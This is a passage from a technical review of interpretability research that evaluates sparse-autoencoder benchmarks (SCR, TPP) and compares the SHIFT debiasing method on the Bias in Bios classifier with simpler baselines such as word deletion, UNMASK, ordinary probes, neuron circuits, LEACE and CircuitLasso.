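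For TPP at $N$ = 50, the threshold is almost as large as the score, so a single run provides very little information. SCR at $N$ = 10 is noisy enough to make small improvements doubtful, but it is still usable because the two SAEs in the earlier table differ by 0.113 at that setting, far more than 0.031. Averaging five runs for each SAE would lower the threshold to about 0.012.

Scores also vary when an SAE is retrained. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, and tracked their scores through training. The variants differed only in how many nested parts of the dictionary each training step used. For SCR at $N$ = 10, the choice of variant explained 9% of the variance, while most of the rest was split about evenly between the training seed and fluctuations within a training run. A different variant scored highest for each of the three seeds, but this would happen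 38% of the time by chance, so it is weak evidence of the problem. Most of the benchmark's other measures also couldn't reliably distinguish these variants.

SCR was better at distinguishing SAEs that differed more. Among four SAEs of two designs and two levels of sparsity, the differences in SCR were 3.5 to 3.9 times as large as its fluctuations during training, for $N$ up to 20. This is consistent with the claim in *SAEBench* that SCR distinguishes Matryoshka SAEs from other designs.

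### Scores that fall during training

Chanin trained those four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens of text and scored them repeatedly during training. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest latent activations in each batch. After the first 100 million tokens, SCR at $N$ = 10 fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. At $N$ = 50 and above, SCR fell in all four SAEs. TPP rose in all four at $N$ = 10 and below, but fell at $N$ = 50 and above.

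This seems to contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who had presented rising scores as evidence that the measures work. They scored 12 SAEs at five points during training and found that SCR increased on average. But they trained for only 200 million tokens, and the SAEs reached about 85% of their final SCR within the first 20 million, a period that Chanin's slopes leave out. *SAEBench* followed SAEs up to 500 million tokens and also found that most of the improvement in many measures came in the first 50 million. SCR may therefore rise steeply at first and then slowly decline. The experiments also used different layers and SAE designs, so timing may not fully explain the disagreement.

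Chanin argues that a measure which falls during training must reflect something other than quality. This is reasonable for a general measure of quality, since reconstruction and most other measures kept improving. It is less certain for a measure of how well a few latents isolate one feature. *SAEBench* notes that feature absorption increases with training time. Absorption would make it harder to remove gender with a fixed number of ablations, so part of the decline could reflect a real drop in how well a few latents isolate gender.

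The falling scores at $N$ = 500 also do not establish Chanin's suggestion that untrained SAEs score higher on SCR than trained ones, because the analysis excluded the starting point of training. In a separate test on the biographies at $N$ = 10, an SAE with random weights had an SCR of −0.002, compared with 0.208 for a trained SAE with the same sparsity.

The same test included an SAE whose latents fired as before but had their directions shuffled. Its SCR was also −0.002. Sparse probing ignores the directions, and its score, measured on fewer datasets, fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. SCR detected the damage, as a measure used to judge ablation should, because ablation subtracts a latent's direction from the activation.

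### SAEs with a known right answer

The true features of real language models are unknown, so Chanin also used *SynthSAEBench*, which generates artificial activations from a known list of features. Each of its 16,384 features has a fixed random direction. To produce an activation, the program chooses which features are present, gives each one a strength, and adds up their directions weighted by strength. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can appear only if its parent does and never together with its siblings. Some features are much more common than others.

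Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on these activations, using five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and measured their true quality in two ways:

- *Direction match* pairs each latent with a true feature and averages the cosine similarity of their directions.
- *Firing match* measures how closely a latent's activity agrees with the presence of the feature it best matches.

For SCR, Chanin chose a target feature and a spurious feature from different trees, and trained the biased probe on activations in which both were present or both were absent. Chanin then ablated the latents associated with the spurious feature and computed the score. For TPP, the classes were four sibling features. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and true quality across the 35 SAEs. A good measure should correlate strongly and positively with at least one kind of quality.

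| Score and kind of quality | $N$ = 10 | $N$ = 100 | $N$ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, direction match | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| SCR, firing match | +0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
| TPP, direction match | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, firing match | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |

SCR tends to rank the SAEs correctly at $N$ = 10, but its correlation with direction match is already negative at $N$ = 50, and at $N$ = 500 it tends to reverse the order. Even at $N$ = 10, SCR scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs higher than a perfect SAE built from the true features.

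To explain the TPP results, Chanin suggests that the metric responds to how an SAE mixes features it represents with features it doesn't. TPP's correlation with direction match was higher on features outside the 4,096 most common, at +0.42 for $N$ = 10 and +0.75 for $N$ = 100. An SAE with 4,096 latents presumably doesn't learn these rarer features, so its TPP score on them shouldn't reflect its quality. The explanation is tentative because the pattern varied a lot in other versions of the synthetic data.

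Chanin doesn't propose a cause for the reversal in SCR, but ablating too many latents could produce it. Suppose an SAE has one latent for gender and one for profession. Ablating the gender latent removes the bias and gives a score close to 1. If $N$ is large enough that the profession latent is ablated too, the classifier can only guess. With the Pythia-70M accuracies, its score would be (50 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or −0.38. A worse SAE that spreads profession over hundreds of latents would lose less information about profession from the same number of ablations, so too large an $N$ would lower its score less than a better SAE's.

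If this is right, the correlation may turn negative at a different $N$ in a language model. Each synthetic concept consists of one or two features, while gender in biographies involves many pronouns, names and other words. Marks and colleagues ablated 55 latents to remove it. In the larger of the two Gemma SAEs, SCR was still rising between 50 and 100 ablations. The synthetic test may also select latents differently from the benchmark, because Chanin describes its selection rule as a difference in mean activation, without the probe weights that the attribution score includes.

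Chanin repeated the test on three other versions of the synthetic data, one with rarer features, one with more common features and one with more variable strengths. For SCR at $N$ = 10, the correlations with direction match were +0.30, −0.10 and +0.90. Chanin considers this range too wide to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, and with so few, the correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.5 even if SCR had no relation to quality. The range is therefore weak evidence that SCR works on some kinds of data and fails on others.

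Probe training also affects the result. Increasing the batch size from the standard 16 to 64 lowered the correlation from +0.79 to +0.54 in the original synthetic data, with the perfect and deliberately damaged SAEs included.

Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong, because its scores are very noisy when $N$ is small and fall during training when $N$ is large. SCR with a large $N$ also seems unsuitable for ranking SAEs. The evidence against SCR with about 10 latents is more mixed. Its correlation with direction match is +0.65, similar to that of sparse probing, which Chanin recommends and whose correlation ranged from +0.48 to +0.87 on features the SAEs should have learned. But SCR gives some imperfect SAEs a higher score than a perfect one, so a high score at that setting doesn't prove that an SAE is good.

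### Removing a bias without identifying it

Even a perfectly reliable SCR score would not directly measure how well a method detects spurious features. Suppose a method selects 20 latents, of which 3 track gender and 17 are inactive on biographies. Ablating all 20 gives the same score as ablating only the 3, although precision is 15% in the first case and 100% in the second. False positives like these are probably common, since ablating random latents barely affected the biography classifier.

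A method can score low and still reveal the bias. Zeroing the selected latents tests whether they contain nearly all of the gender information, but a person may need to recognise only one of them to discover the bias. If an SAE has 50 similar latents for female pronouns, zeroing the top 10 may leave the classifier almost as biased as before, but anyone who reads those 10 will see the problem. The same can happen when much of the bias runs through the SAE's error.

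The version of SCR in *SAEBench* measures detection less directly because it selects latents with a probe trained on gender labels. Deleting gendered words might also remove the bias. According to a discussion of *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios*, however, deleting words requires knowing about the correlation first, whereas SHIFT can expose one that nobody had noticed, an advantage that SCR does not measure.

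A removal score is more informative about detection when the latents were chosen without gender labels, as in the original SHIFT experiment. A large gain in accuracy then shows that at least some of the chosen latents carried the bias. It doesn't show which ones, or whether the person who rejected them understood what they represented. Ablating the chosen latents one at a time, and measuring gender accuracy as well as profession accuracy, would help identify the latents responsible.

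## Simpler baselines and how well they do

SHIFT removed nearly all of the gender bias from the Pythia-70M biography classifier, but a quicker method without sparse autoencoders might have done as well. Several researchers have since tried such methods on the biographies and on other tasks.

### What a fair baseline has to share

A fair baseline uses the same data as the method it is compared with. A classifier trained on the balanced set will usually beat one trained on the ambiguous set, even if the second uses a more sophisticated training method, so comparing them mostly measures the value of the extra data.

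The baseline should also start from the same knowledge of the spurious feature as the method it is compared with. Deleting pronouns requires knowing that gender is the problem, while SHIFT is designed for cases where this isn't known. An unequal comparison can still be informative if the method with more information does worse. For example, the neuron skyline had access to gender labels but did worse than SHIFT.

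The methods being compared should also get similar amounts of compute and researcher effort. Training a set of SAEs takes a lot of compute, while deleting words takes almost none. If researchers try thirty versions of one method and one version of the other, then report the best score on the test data, the first method has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

### Deleting words

Researchers who repeated the SHIFT experiment on Pythia-70M split the 55 ablated latents into the 10 from the SAE just after the embedding and the 45 from the rest of the model. They also removed pronouns, possessives and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text, with the same ambiguous labels. The table compares their results with those of Marks and colleagues, in percent on the balanced set.

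| Change | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| 10 embedding latents ablated | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| 45 other latents ablated | 84 | 58.5 |
| All 55 latents ablated | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| All 55 ablated, classifier retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words removed, classifier at layer 4 | 86.5 | – |
| Gendered words removed, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |

As Karvonen and colleagues had also found, the embedding latents had a larger effect than all the others combined. Alone, they raised profession accuracy by about 24 points, while the others raised it by about 22. Using both sets raised it by only 27, so they seem to carry mostly the same signal, which starts in the words themselves and passes through the later layers.

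The design of the classifier helps to explain this. It averages the activations over all tokens before it applies its weights. If it sat directly on the embeddings $e_t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, its output would be

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_t e_t + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (w \cdot e_t) + b$$

If the classifier read the token embeddings directly, each token would add a fixed score $w \cdot e_t$ regardless of context, and the classifier's output would be a weighted word count. The real classifier reads layer 4, but the residual stream carries the embeddings forward, and much of the word count is probably still present there.

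The same researchers trained a classifier of this kind on a different model's embeddings, and the results show that telling nurses from professors in this dataset barely requires a language model. After they removed the gendered words from its biased training data, the classifier reached 92.7% on the balanced set. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 89% in the same run.

Layer 1 was the only layer at which word deletion matched SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had put their classifier, word deletion was almost seven points behind. This may be because by layer 4 the model has combined the remaining clues, such as "husband", into a clearer signal of gender. Someone with only the ambiguous set would have had no obvious way to know that layer 1 was better.

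The researchers conclude that the dataset is too easy to validate SHIFT, but state that their results don't show SHIFT is a bad method. An SAE whose latents responded only to particular words would have been good enough for this task. They suggest testing SHIFT on classifiers that depend on something the model has to work out from context, such as a probe for deception or a reward model that scores answers that agree with the user above correct ones.

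A version of word deletion that uses the same information as SHIFT would rank words by how strongly they predict the label in the ambiguous set, and a person would remove those unrelated to profession. "She" and "he" would surely rank near the top, along with words like "nursing" and "research". Input saliency, which finds most planted single words in BERT, could supply a similar list. For biographies, either list would probably reveal the gender bias without an SAE.

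### Proposing patterns and testing them with edited texts

A list of single words can't include cues such as the length of a text or the overlap between two sentences. UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava, looks for such patterns without using the classifier's activations:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it proposes up to five surface patterns and writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text.
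2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code does what its description claims. GPT-4o rewrites faulty code, and the system merges near-duplicates.
3. The system runs the code on all the examples. It keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking, then picks the ten best.
4. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it usually goes with. If the classifier still predicts that label unusually often, the pattern passes.
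5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the true label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the original label.

A classifier counts as using a pattern if the edits lower its probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

Step 3 measures association with an *odds ratio*. For a pattern $b$ and a label $y$,

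$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(y \mid b)\,/\,P(\text{not } y \mid b)}{P(y \mid \text{not } b)\,/\,P(\text{not } y \mid \text{not } b)}$$

In the natural language inference data, negation words in the second sentence have an odds ratio of 2.86 for "contradiction", where 1 means no association. About 53% of sentence pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with about 28% of pairs without one.

In one edited pair, about temples in Nepal, the second sentence originally used "neither" and "no one" to deny that Hindu and Buddhist temples may be pagodas. The edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead, so it still contradicts the first sentence but contains none of the listed negation words.

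For this task, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and ten remained after step 3. They included known shortcuts, such as treating shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. Removing the nine patterns that BERT used lowered the probability of the associated label by 7 to 15 points. The three that RoBERTa did not use were all linked to contradictions.

The tenth pattern had the highest odds ratio, 10.0, but failed the test on both models. It combines a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data needn't affect the model. But the average drop was 7.4 points, about as large as for some confirmed patterns, and the test used only 27 edited pairs. They estimate that it had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

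The edits can test whether a classifier depends on a pattern, but not whether the pattern is spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the system on film reviews, where it proposed words such as "terrible" and "excellent". None of the 13 patterns they could test affected BERT's predictions. They had expected this because these words express what the task measures. BERT presumably uses such words, but an edit that keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words, and BERT seems to recognise those too.

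Results on online comments labelled for toxicity are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect of any pattern there, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, but insults are arguably part of what the task is meant to measure. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the figure may overstate the effect of insults.

The patterns the system finds can be used as group labels. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's last layer on a set of comments in which each pattern was equally common in toxic and harmless ones. They measured worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, formed from two labels and eight identities such as "Muslim" or "female". They also repeated this with patterns from simpler searches in place of their own. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

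| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 59.0 ± 1.3 |
| Words most associated with a label | 64.8 ± 6.9 |
| The same words, filtered by step 3 | 68.2 ± 0.9 |
| Language model proposals, unfiltered | 65.1 ± 4.2 |
| UNMASK | 71.8 ± 1.9 |

An earlier study reached 70.1% with identity labels assigned by people. The words most associated with a label were all insults, whereas the UNMASK patterns covered six of the eight identities. They missed "male" and "female", so they would not have alerted anyone to a gender bias.

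UNMASK's advantage over word statistics depends on how the researchers remove the bias. They also tried *product of experts*, which trains a small model on the patterns alone so that the main model is less likely to learn them. With this method, word statistics reached 69.3% and UNMASK 66.0%. On a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 60.5% with word statistics and to 63.8% with UNMASK, so word statistics achieved most of the improvement. The first figure comes from a single run, and results varied a lot between runs, so the difference between word statistics and UNMASK may not be real.

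A full run on natural language inference cost less than ten dollars in language model fees, far less than training SAEs. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the system can find only patterns that a line of code can express, which excludes topic and style. Step 4 and the retraining also need examples where the pattern and the label disagree, which an ambiguous set lacks. An optional filter rejects any pattern present in more than 90% of the examples with a label, on the assumption that such a pattern is part of the label's definition. On the biographies, this filter might discard the pronouns, because nearly every female nurse's biography probably contains "she" or "her".

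### Ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 binary classification datasets. The tasks range from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most experiments use Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text.

To build an SAE probe, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They hoped that using a few meaningful latents would make it harder for the probe to learn accidental patterns. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

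In most of the tests, they imitated a person who must choose among several methods without seeing the test data. For each dataset, they took the method that did best on validation data and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes didn't help with small training sets or unbalanced classes either. In separate direct comparisons, SAE probes were no better than logistic regression when the training data had wrong labels, and they were often worse on data that differed from the training data.

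One experiment shows how much the effort put into a baseline can matter. An earlier study by other researchers had found that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones when they used each latent's maximum over all tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* repeats this on 60 datasets. SAE probes that used every token beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when both kinds read only the last token. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. The researchers then gave them a way to use the whole text:

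$$\sum_t \text{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The probe learns $q$, which determines each token's weight, and $v$, which determines what the probe extracts from that token. When this baseline was included, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won dropped to 8.7%.

Spurious latents were not the main reason SAE probes did poorly on changed data. When the researchers cut eight-latent probes for three tasks to the single latent that a language model ranked most relevant, the AUC rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, they report an increase of 0.077 but conclude that the task needs all eight latents, so the figure may be a decrease.

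These gains were much smaller than the losses on changed data. Another cause is illustrated by a latent for the phrase "living room", which had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. A judge who read its description would have kept it as the intended feature.

In two datasets, SAE latents revealed flaws that the researchers had not been looking for. One dataset contains human and ChatGPT texts, and a latent that fired mainly on full stops separated them with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. This difference, which nobody had planted, is a spurious feature in the strict sense.

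The researchers then checked whether an ordinary probe could have revealed the punctuation cue. They ran their logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. However, they ran this check only after the latent had pointed to punctuation. Counting the last characters of the texts in each class would also have revealed the cue, if someone had thought to do it.

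The other flawed dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled grammatical. Three language models voted on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, and their vote differed from the label for about a quarter of them. Logistic regression also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. The latent agreed with the vote far more often than logistic regression did on the mislabelled sentences, but the two were about equally accurate over all sentences. The latent must therefore have done worse than logistic regression on the correctly labelled ones.

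The same check would be a natural baseline for SHIFT. One could run the biased biography classifier on individual words of general text and read the words with the highest and lowest scores, which would probably include pronouns. The researchers note that a single probe gives one ranking that mixes everything it responds to, while SAE latents can separate several cues. This limitation makes little difference when there is a single strong cue, such as a full stop, but it would matter more for a classifier that relied on several weak cues.

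### Neurons instead of latents

Marks and colleagues had found neurons much worse than latents, both for explaining subject-verb agreement and for removing gender from the biography classifier. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model they mainly studied, an MLP with input $x$ computes

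$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Earlier work on circuits had treated the entries of the output $m$ as neurons. Arora and colleagues use the entries of $h$. The nonlinear function acts on each entry of $h$ separately, which gives training a reason to assign them distinct roles. Each entry of $m$ is a mixture of all the entries of $h$.

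They ran the agreement test of Marks and colleagues, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to score it. With integrated gradients, circuits made from $h$ were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made from $m$. Using $h$ instead of $m$ removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE latents. The results were similar in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

To close the rest of the gap, they changed the scoring method to *RelP*. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in a neuron by a gradient, but it takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy freezes attention and normalisation, as an attribution graph does, and also the nonlinear part of SiLU. The MLP then becomes a product of two linear functions of $x$, and using its gradient would count every effect twice. For example, if $y = 2x \cdot 3x = 6x^2$ and $x = 1$, the output is 6, but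 the gradient times the input is 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needs one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients tested needs ten. It also worked with only single sentences and no matching pairs, which is all someone has when searching for an unknown spurious feature.

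Arora and colleagues did not test these neurons on a biased classifier, so it is unknown whether they would make the neuron version of SHIFT work. On the biographies, it might fail even with a sparse circuit, because much of the gender signal comes directly from the word embeddings and the residual stream carries it to the classifier without passing through any MLP. Ablating MLP neurons wouldn't remove that part of the signal. The neurons in the SHIFT experiment also did not keep gender and profession apart, and a small circuit for verb agreement doesn't show that the neurons in $h$ do.

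A person would also have to understand the neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many to interpret easily. They found 257 important neurons for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, then chose 23 by hand whose automatic descriptions made sense. The 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. But the researchers already knew from earlier work with transcoders which groups to expect.

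Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also found no advantage for SAEs over neurons in a different kind of test, which is part of their benchmark *MIB*. A method has to find the part of an activation vector that represents a given variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. They then replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the model behaves as if only the variable had changed. The neurons in this comparison were the plain entries of the vector, which Arora and colleagues consider the weaker choice of neuron.

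*Distributed alignment search* did best in this test. It learns new directions from pairs of inputs for which the correct result of the swap is known. As with a gender probe, researchers have to specify which variable to look for. The benchmark's tasks are arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, school science and keeping track of names. None of them requires separating a spurious feature from an intended one, so the results don't contradict the finding that latents worked better on the biographies.

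### Erasing a feature with known labels

When the spurious feature is known and researchers have labels for it, they can remove it from the activations directly. A standard method is *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure. It makes the smallest average change to the activations that prevents any linear probe from detecting the feature. For a feature with two values, such as gender in the biographies, the new activation is

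$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $\delta$ is the average for women minus the average for men, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries of the activation vary together. The fraction measures how far an activation lies toward the women's side. On average it is larger by 1 for women than for men, so subtracting $\delta$ times the fraction makes the two averages equal. A linear probe for gender then can't do better than one that ignores the activations. The activations may still encode gender nonlinearly, and later layers could use that.

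LEACE needs no SAE and no search through latents. Like a gender probe, it needs gender labels from outside the ambiguous set, because in that set $\delta$ is also the difference between nurses and professors. It is therefore a fair baseline for methods that use a gender probe to choose latents, but a skyline for SHIFT, which doesn't use those labels.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried LEACE, among other methods, for removing the patterns that UNMASK had found. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the best result from any method they tried.

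| Task and model | Measure | Original | LEACE | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | worst group | 62.1 | 35.2 | 73.9 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | worst group | 71.3 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| Toxic comments, BERT | worst group | 59.0 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | worst group | 55.7 | 64.6 | 72.1 |
| Film reviews, BERT | average | 92.1 | 72.2 | 92.0 |

LEACE helped on toxic comments, though less than retraining the last layer did. In BERT, it seriously hurt performance on the other two tasks, including a drop of about 15 points in ordinary accuracy on natural language inference.

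The choice of what to erase probably caused part of the damage. On film reviews, the patterns were words like "terrible" and "excellent", so LEACE removed the sentiment that the classifier was supposed to detect. On natural language inference, it erased several patterns that all correlate with the labels, and it likely removed some of the intended feature too. Erasing gender from a balanced set of biographies would be much easier, because the difference between the averages for women and men contains little information about profession.

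## When a graph finds what simpler methods miss

Deleting gendered words, which requires no graph, can debias the biography classifier about as well as SHIFT. A graph takes more compute to build and more time to read than a ranking of latents at the classifier's layer, so it is worth building only if it reveals something the ranking misses. A constructed example shows how it could.

### A latent that mixes two features

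Suppose that $t$ is 1 when a biography contains nursing vocabulary and $g$ is 1 when it contains female pronouns. An early layer has a separate latent for each. The layer that the probe reads has only one relevant latent, which combines them:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(0.6\,t + 0.4\,g)$$

The probe multiplies $h$ by 5, so the output is 5 for a female nurse, whose $h$ is 1. Probe attribution gives $h$ a score of 5 and finds nothing else. A person who inspects $h$ must either keep it and its bias, or ablate it and lose both profession and gender.

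A graph goes one step further back, to the latents that feed into $h$. The edge from the nursing latent to $h$ has weight 5 × 0.6 = 3, and the edge from the pronoun latent has weight 5 × 0.4 = 2. A researcher can then set $g$ to zero in the early layer and leave $t$ unchanged.

| Biography | $t$ | $g$ | Output | After ablating $h$ | After cutting $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
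| Male nurse | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Female professor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Male professor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ambiguous set contains only female nurses and male professors, so any threshold between 0 and 5 fits the training labels. With a threshold of 1, the classifier mistakes female professors for nurses, and cutting $g$ corrects this. With a threshold of 4, it misses the male nurses, and cutting $g$ makes it miss the female nurses too, until retraining moves the threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, all four predictions are right even though the score depends on gender.

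The split into 3 and 2 works because $h$ adds its inputs. If $h$ were $\text{ReLU}(t + g - 1)$, it would fire only when both features were present, and removing either one would take the output from 5 to 0. A graph would still show that pronouns matter, but removing them would also remove the intended feature's effect.

The example doesn't strictly need edges, because a gradient-based ranking of the early layer's latents would also give 3 and 2. The edges additionally show that both signals pass through $h$. This is useful if the pronoun latent also feeds something the classifier should keep, because one could then cut only that latent's connection to $h$. SHIFT doesn't do this, since it ablates whole latents.

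Suppose instead that the probe's layer has two latents, $0.6\,t$ and $0.4\,g$, and the probe multiplies each by 5. Probe attribution gives scores of 3 and 2, and ablating the gender latent leaves the profession score unchanged. A graph would add two early latents to inspect but no new information about what to remove.

### When to expect a graph to help

The example suggests that a graph, or at least a look at earlier layers, should help when the model merges the spurious feature with the intended one before they reach the classifier. If the model writes both features along a single direction, no dictionary at that layer can separate them. But if the activations still hold two directions and a narrow SAE has blended them into one latent, a better SAE at the same layer would separate them. In either case, the graph helps only if the earlier latents represent the two features separately. Otherwise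 it traces the prediction back to another mixture.

A graph might also help with a cue that takes the model several steps to compute. A latent for "she" needs little explanation, but a reward model that prefers answers agreeing with the user has to represent the user's opinion, represent the answer's position and compare the two. The texts that most activate the resulting latent might have no topic in common, and a judge could easily label it "good answer" and keep it. Seeing the latents that feed into it would make that mistake less likely. But comparing distant parts of a text probably depends on attention, and a standard attribution graph freezes the attention patterns, so it could omit the comparison step.

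Another problem is distinguishing the features a model uses from those that are merely present. For a linear probe on the SAE's own layer, the attribution score is enough, because a latent scores zero if the probe doesn't use its direction. The problem is harder for a language model's own answer, where Palit and colleagues found many latents that affected a probe but not the next token. Even there, ablating latents one at a time would be enough to find the ones in use. A graph helps researchers choose which latents to ablate and form hypotheses about how their effects reach the output.

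None of this shows what a latent represents. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "el" for the doctor. Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that one neuron controls the choice of "el". The neuron may detect doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it may detect men and only express a gender that the model has established some other way. On data like the training data, the neuron's activations and effect would be the same in both cases.

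Graphs have this limitation too. Tracing the neuron's inputs on the same data would lead to earlier units that are just as ambiguous, unless some of them fire on recognisable words. Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation has to hold on inputs where the two properties don't occur together, such as sentences about female doctors.

By these criteria, a graph is unlikely to show an advantage on the biographies, because the cue consists mostly of single words, the classifier is linear, and gender has its own latents.

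### CircuitLasso on the biographies

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a cheaper way to build a graph, which they call *CircuitLasso*. They run the language model once on each text, average every latent's activation over the tokens, and use regression to predict the latents of a later layer from those of an earlier one:

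$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \lVert Z_{\text{late}} - A^\top Z_{\text{early}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

Each column of $Z$ contains the activations for one text. Each nonzero entry of $A$ becomes an edge, and the penalty $\lambda$ keeps most entries at zero. A second regression predicts the task's label from the latents of one layer. The method needs no gradients through the model and no interventions.

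That saves time, but it makes the edges correlational. In the constructed example, $t$ and $g$ are equal on every text in the ambiguous set. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 predict $h$ perfectly, but so do 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, and the penalty is the same for all three, so the regression can't recover the split that makes the graph useful. A gradient can recover it because it measures the response to each input separately. Real latents seldom coincide exactly, but latents for nursing words and female pronouns would be strongly correlated in this data.

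In Yin and colleagues' own case study of GPT-2 small, the graph connects a latent for hunger and thirst to a later latent for words ending in "-self". They call this a spurious correlation and suspect that the two concepts often appear in the same sentence in the data, as in "He said that himself was hungry." An edge like this may reveal a quirk of the dataset, but it doesn't show that the model uses one concept to compute the other. The same graph contains a latent in layer 9 that seems to combine the concepts of two latents in layer 8. This resembles the merging in the constructed example, though the researchers picked the paths for illustration.

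They also tested the method on small transformers whose true circuits are known, using larger components instead of latents. In the 16 main cases, the true circuit has 3.3 edges on average. CircuitLasso missed 1.9 of them and added 0.4 false ones, while integrated gradients missed 1.65 and added 0.54. These totals, 2.3 and 2.2 errors, are only moderately better than the 3.3 errors of a graph with no edges. CircuitLasso took about a third as long as integrated gradients.

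For the biographies, Yin and colleagues used a single layer and only the regression that predicts the label, which they describe as equivalent to training a sparse linear classifier on SAE latents. They ranked the latents by the size of their coefficients, identified the gender-related ones by hand, set them to zero and passed the rest to the classifier. There were no edges between latents, so the experiment doesn't test whether a graph helps. It compares this ranking, SHIFT, and a linear probe on SAE latents with none removed. Each cell gives profession accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent on the balanced set.

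| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| Linear probe on SAE latents | 84.0 / 70.0 | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
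| Oracle | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

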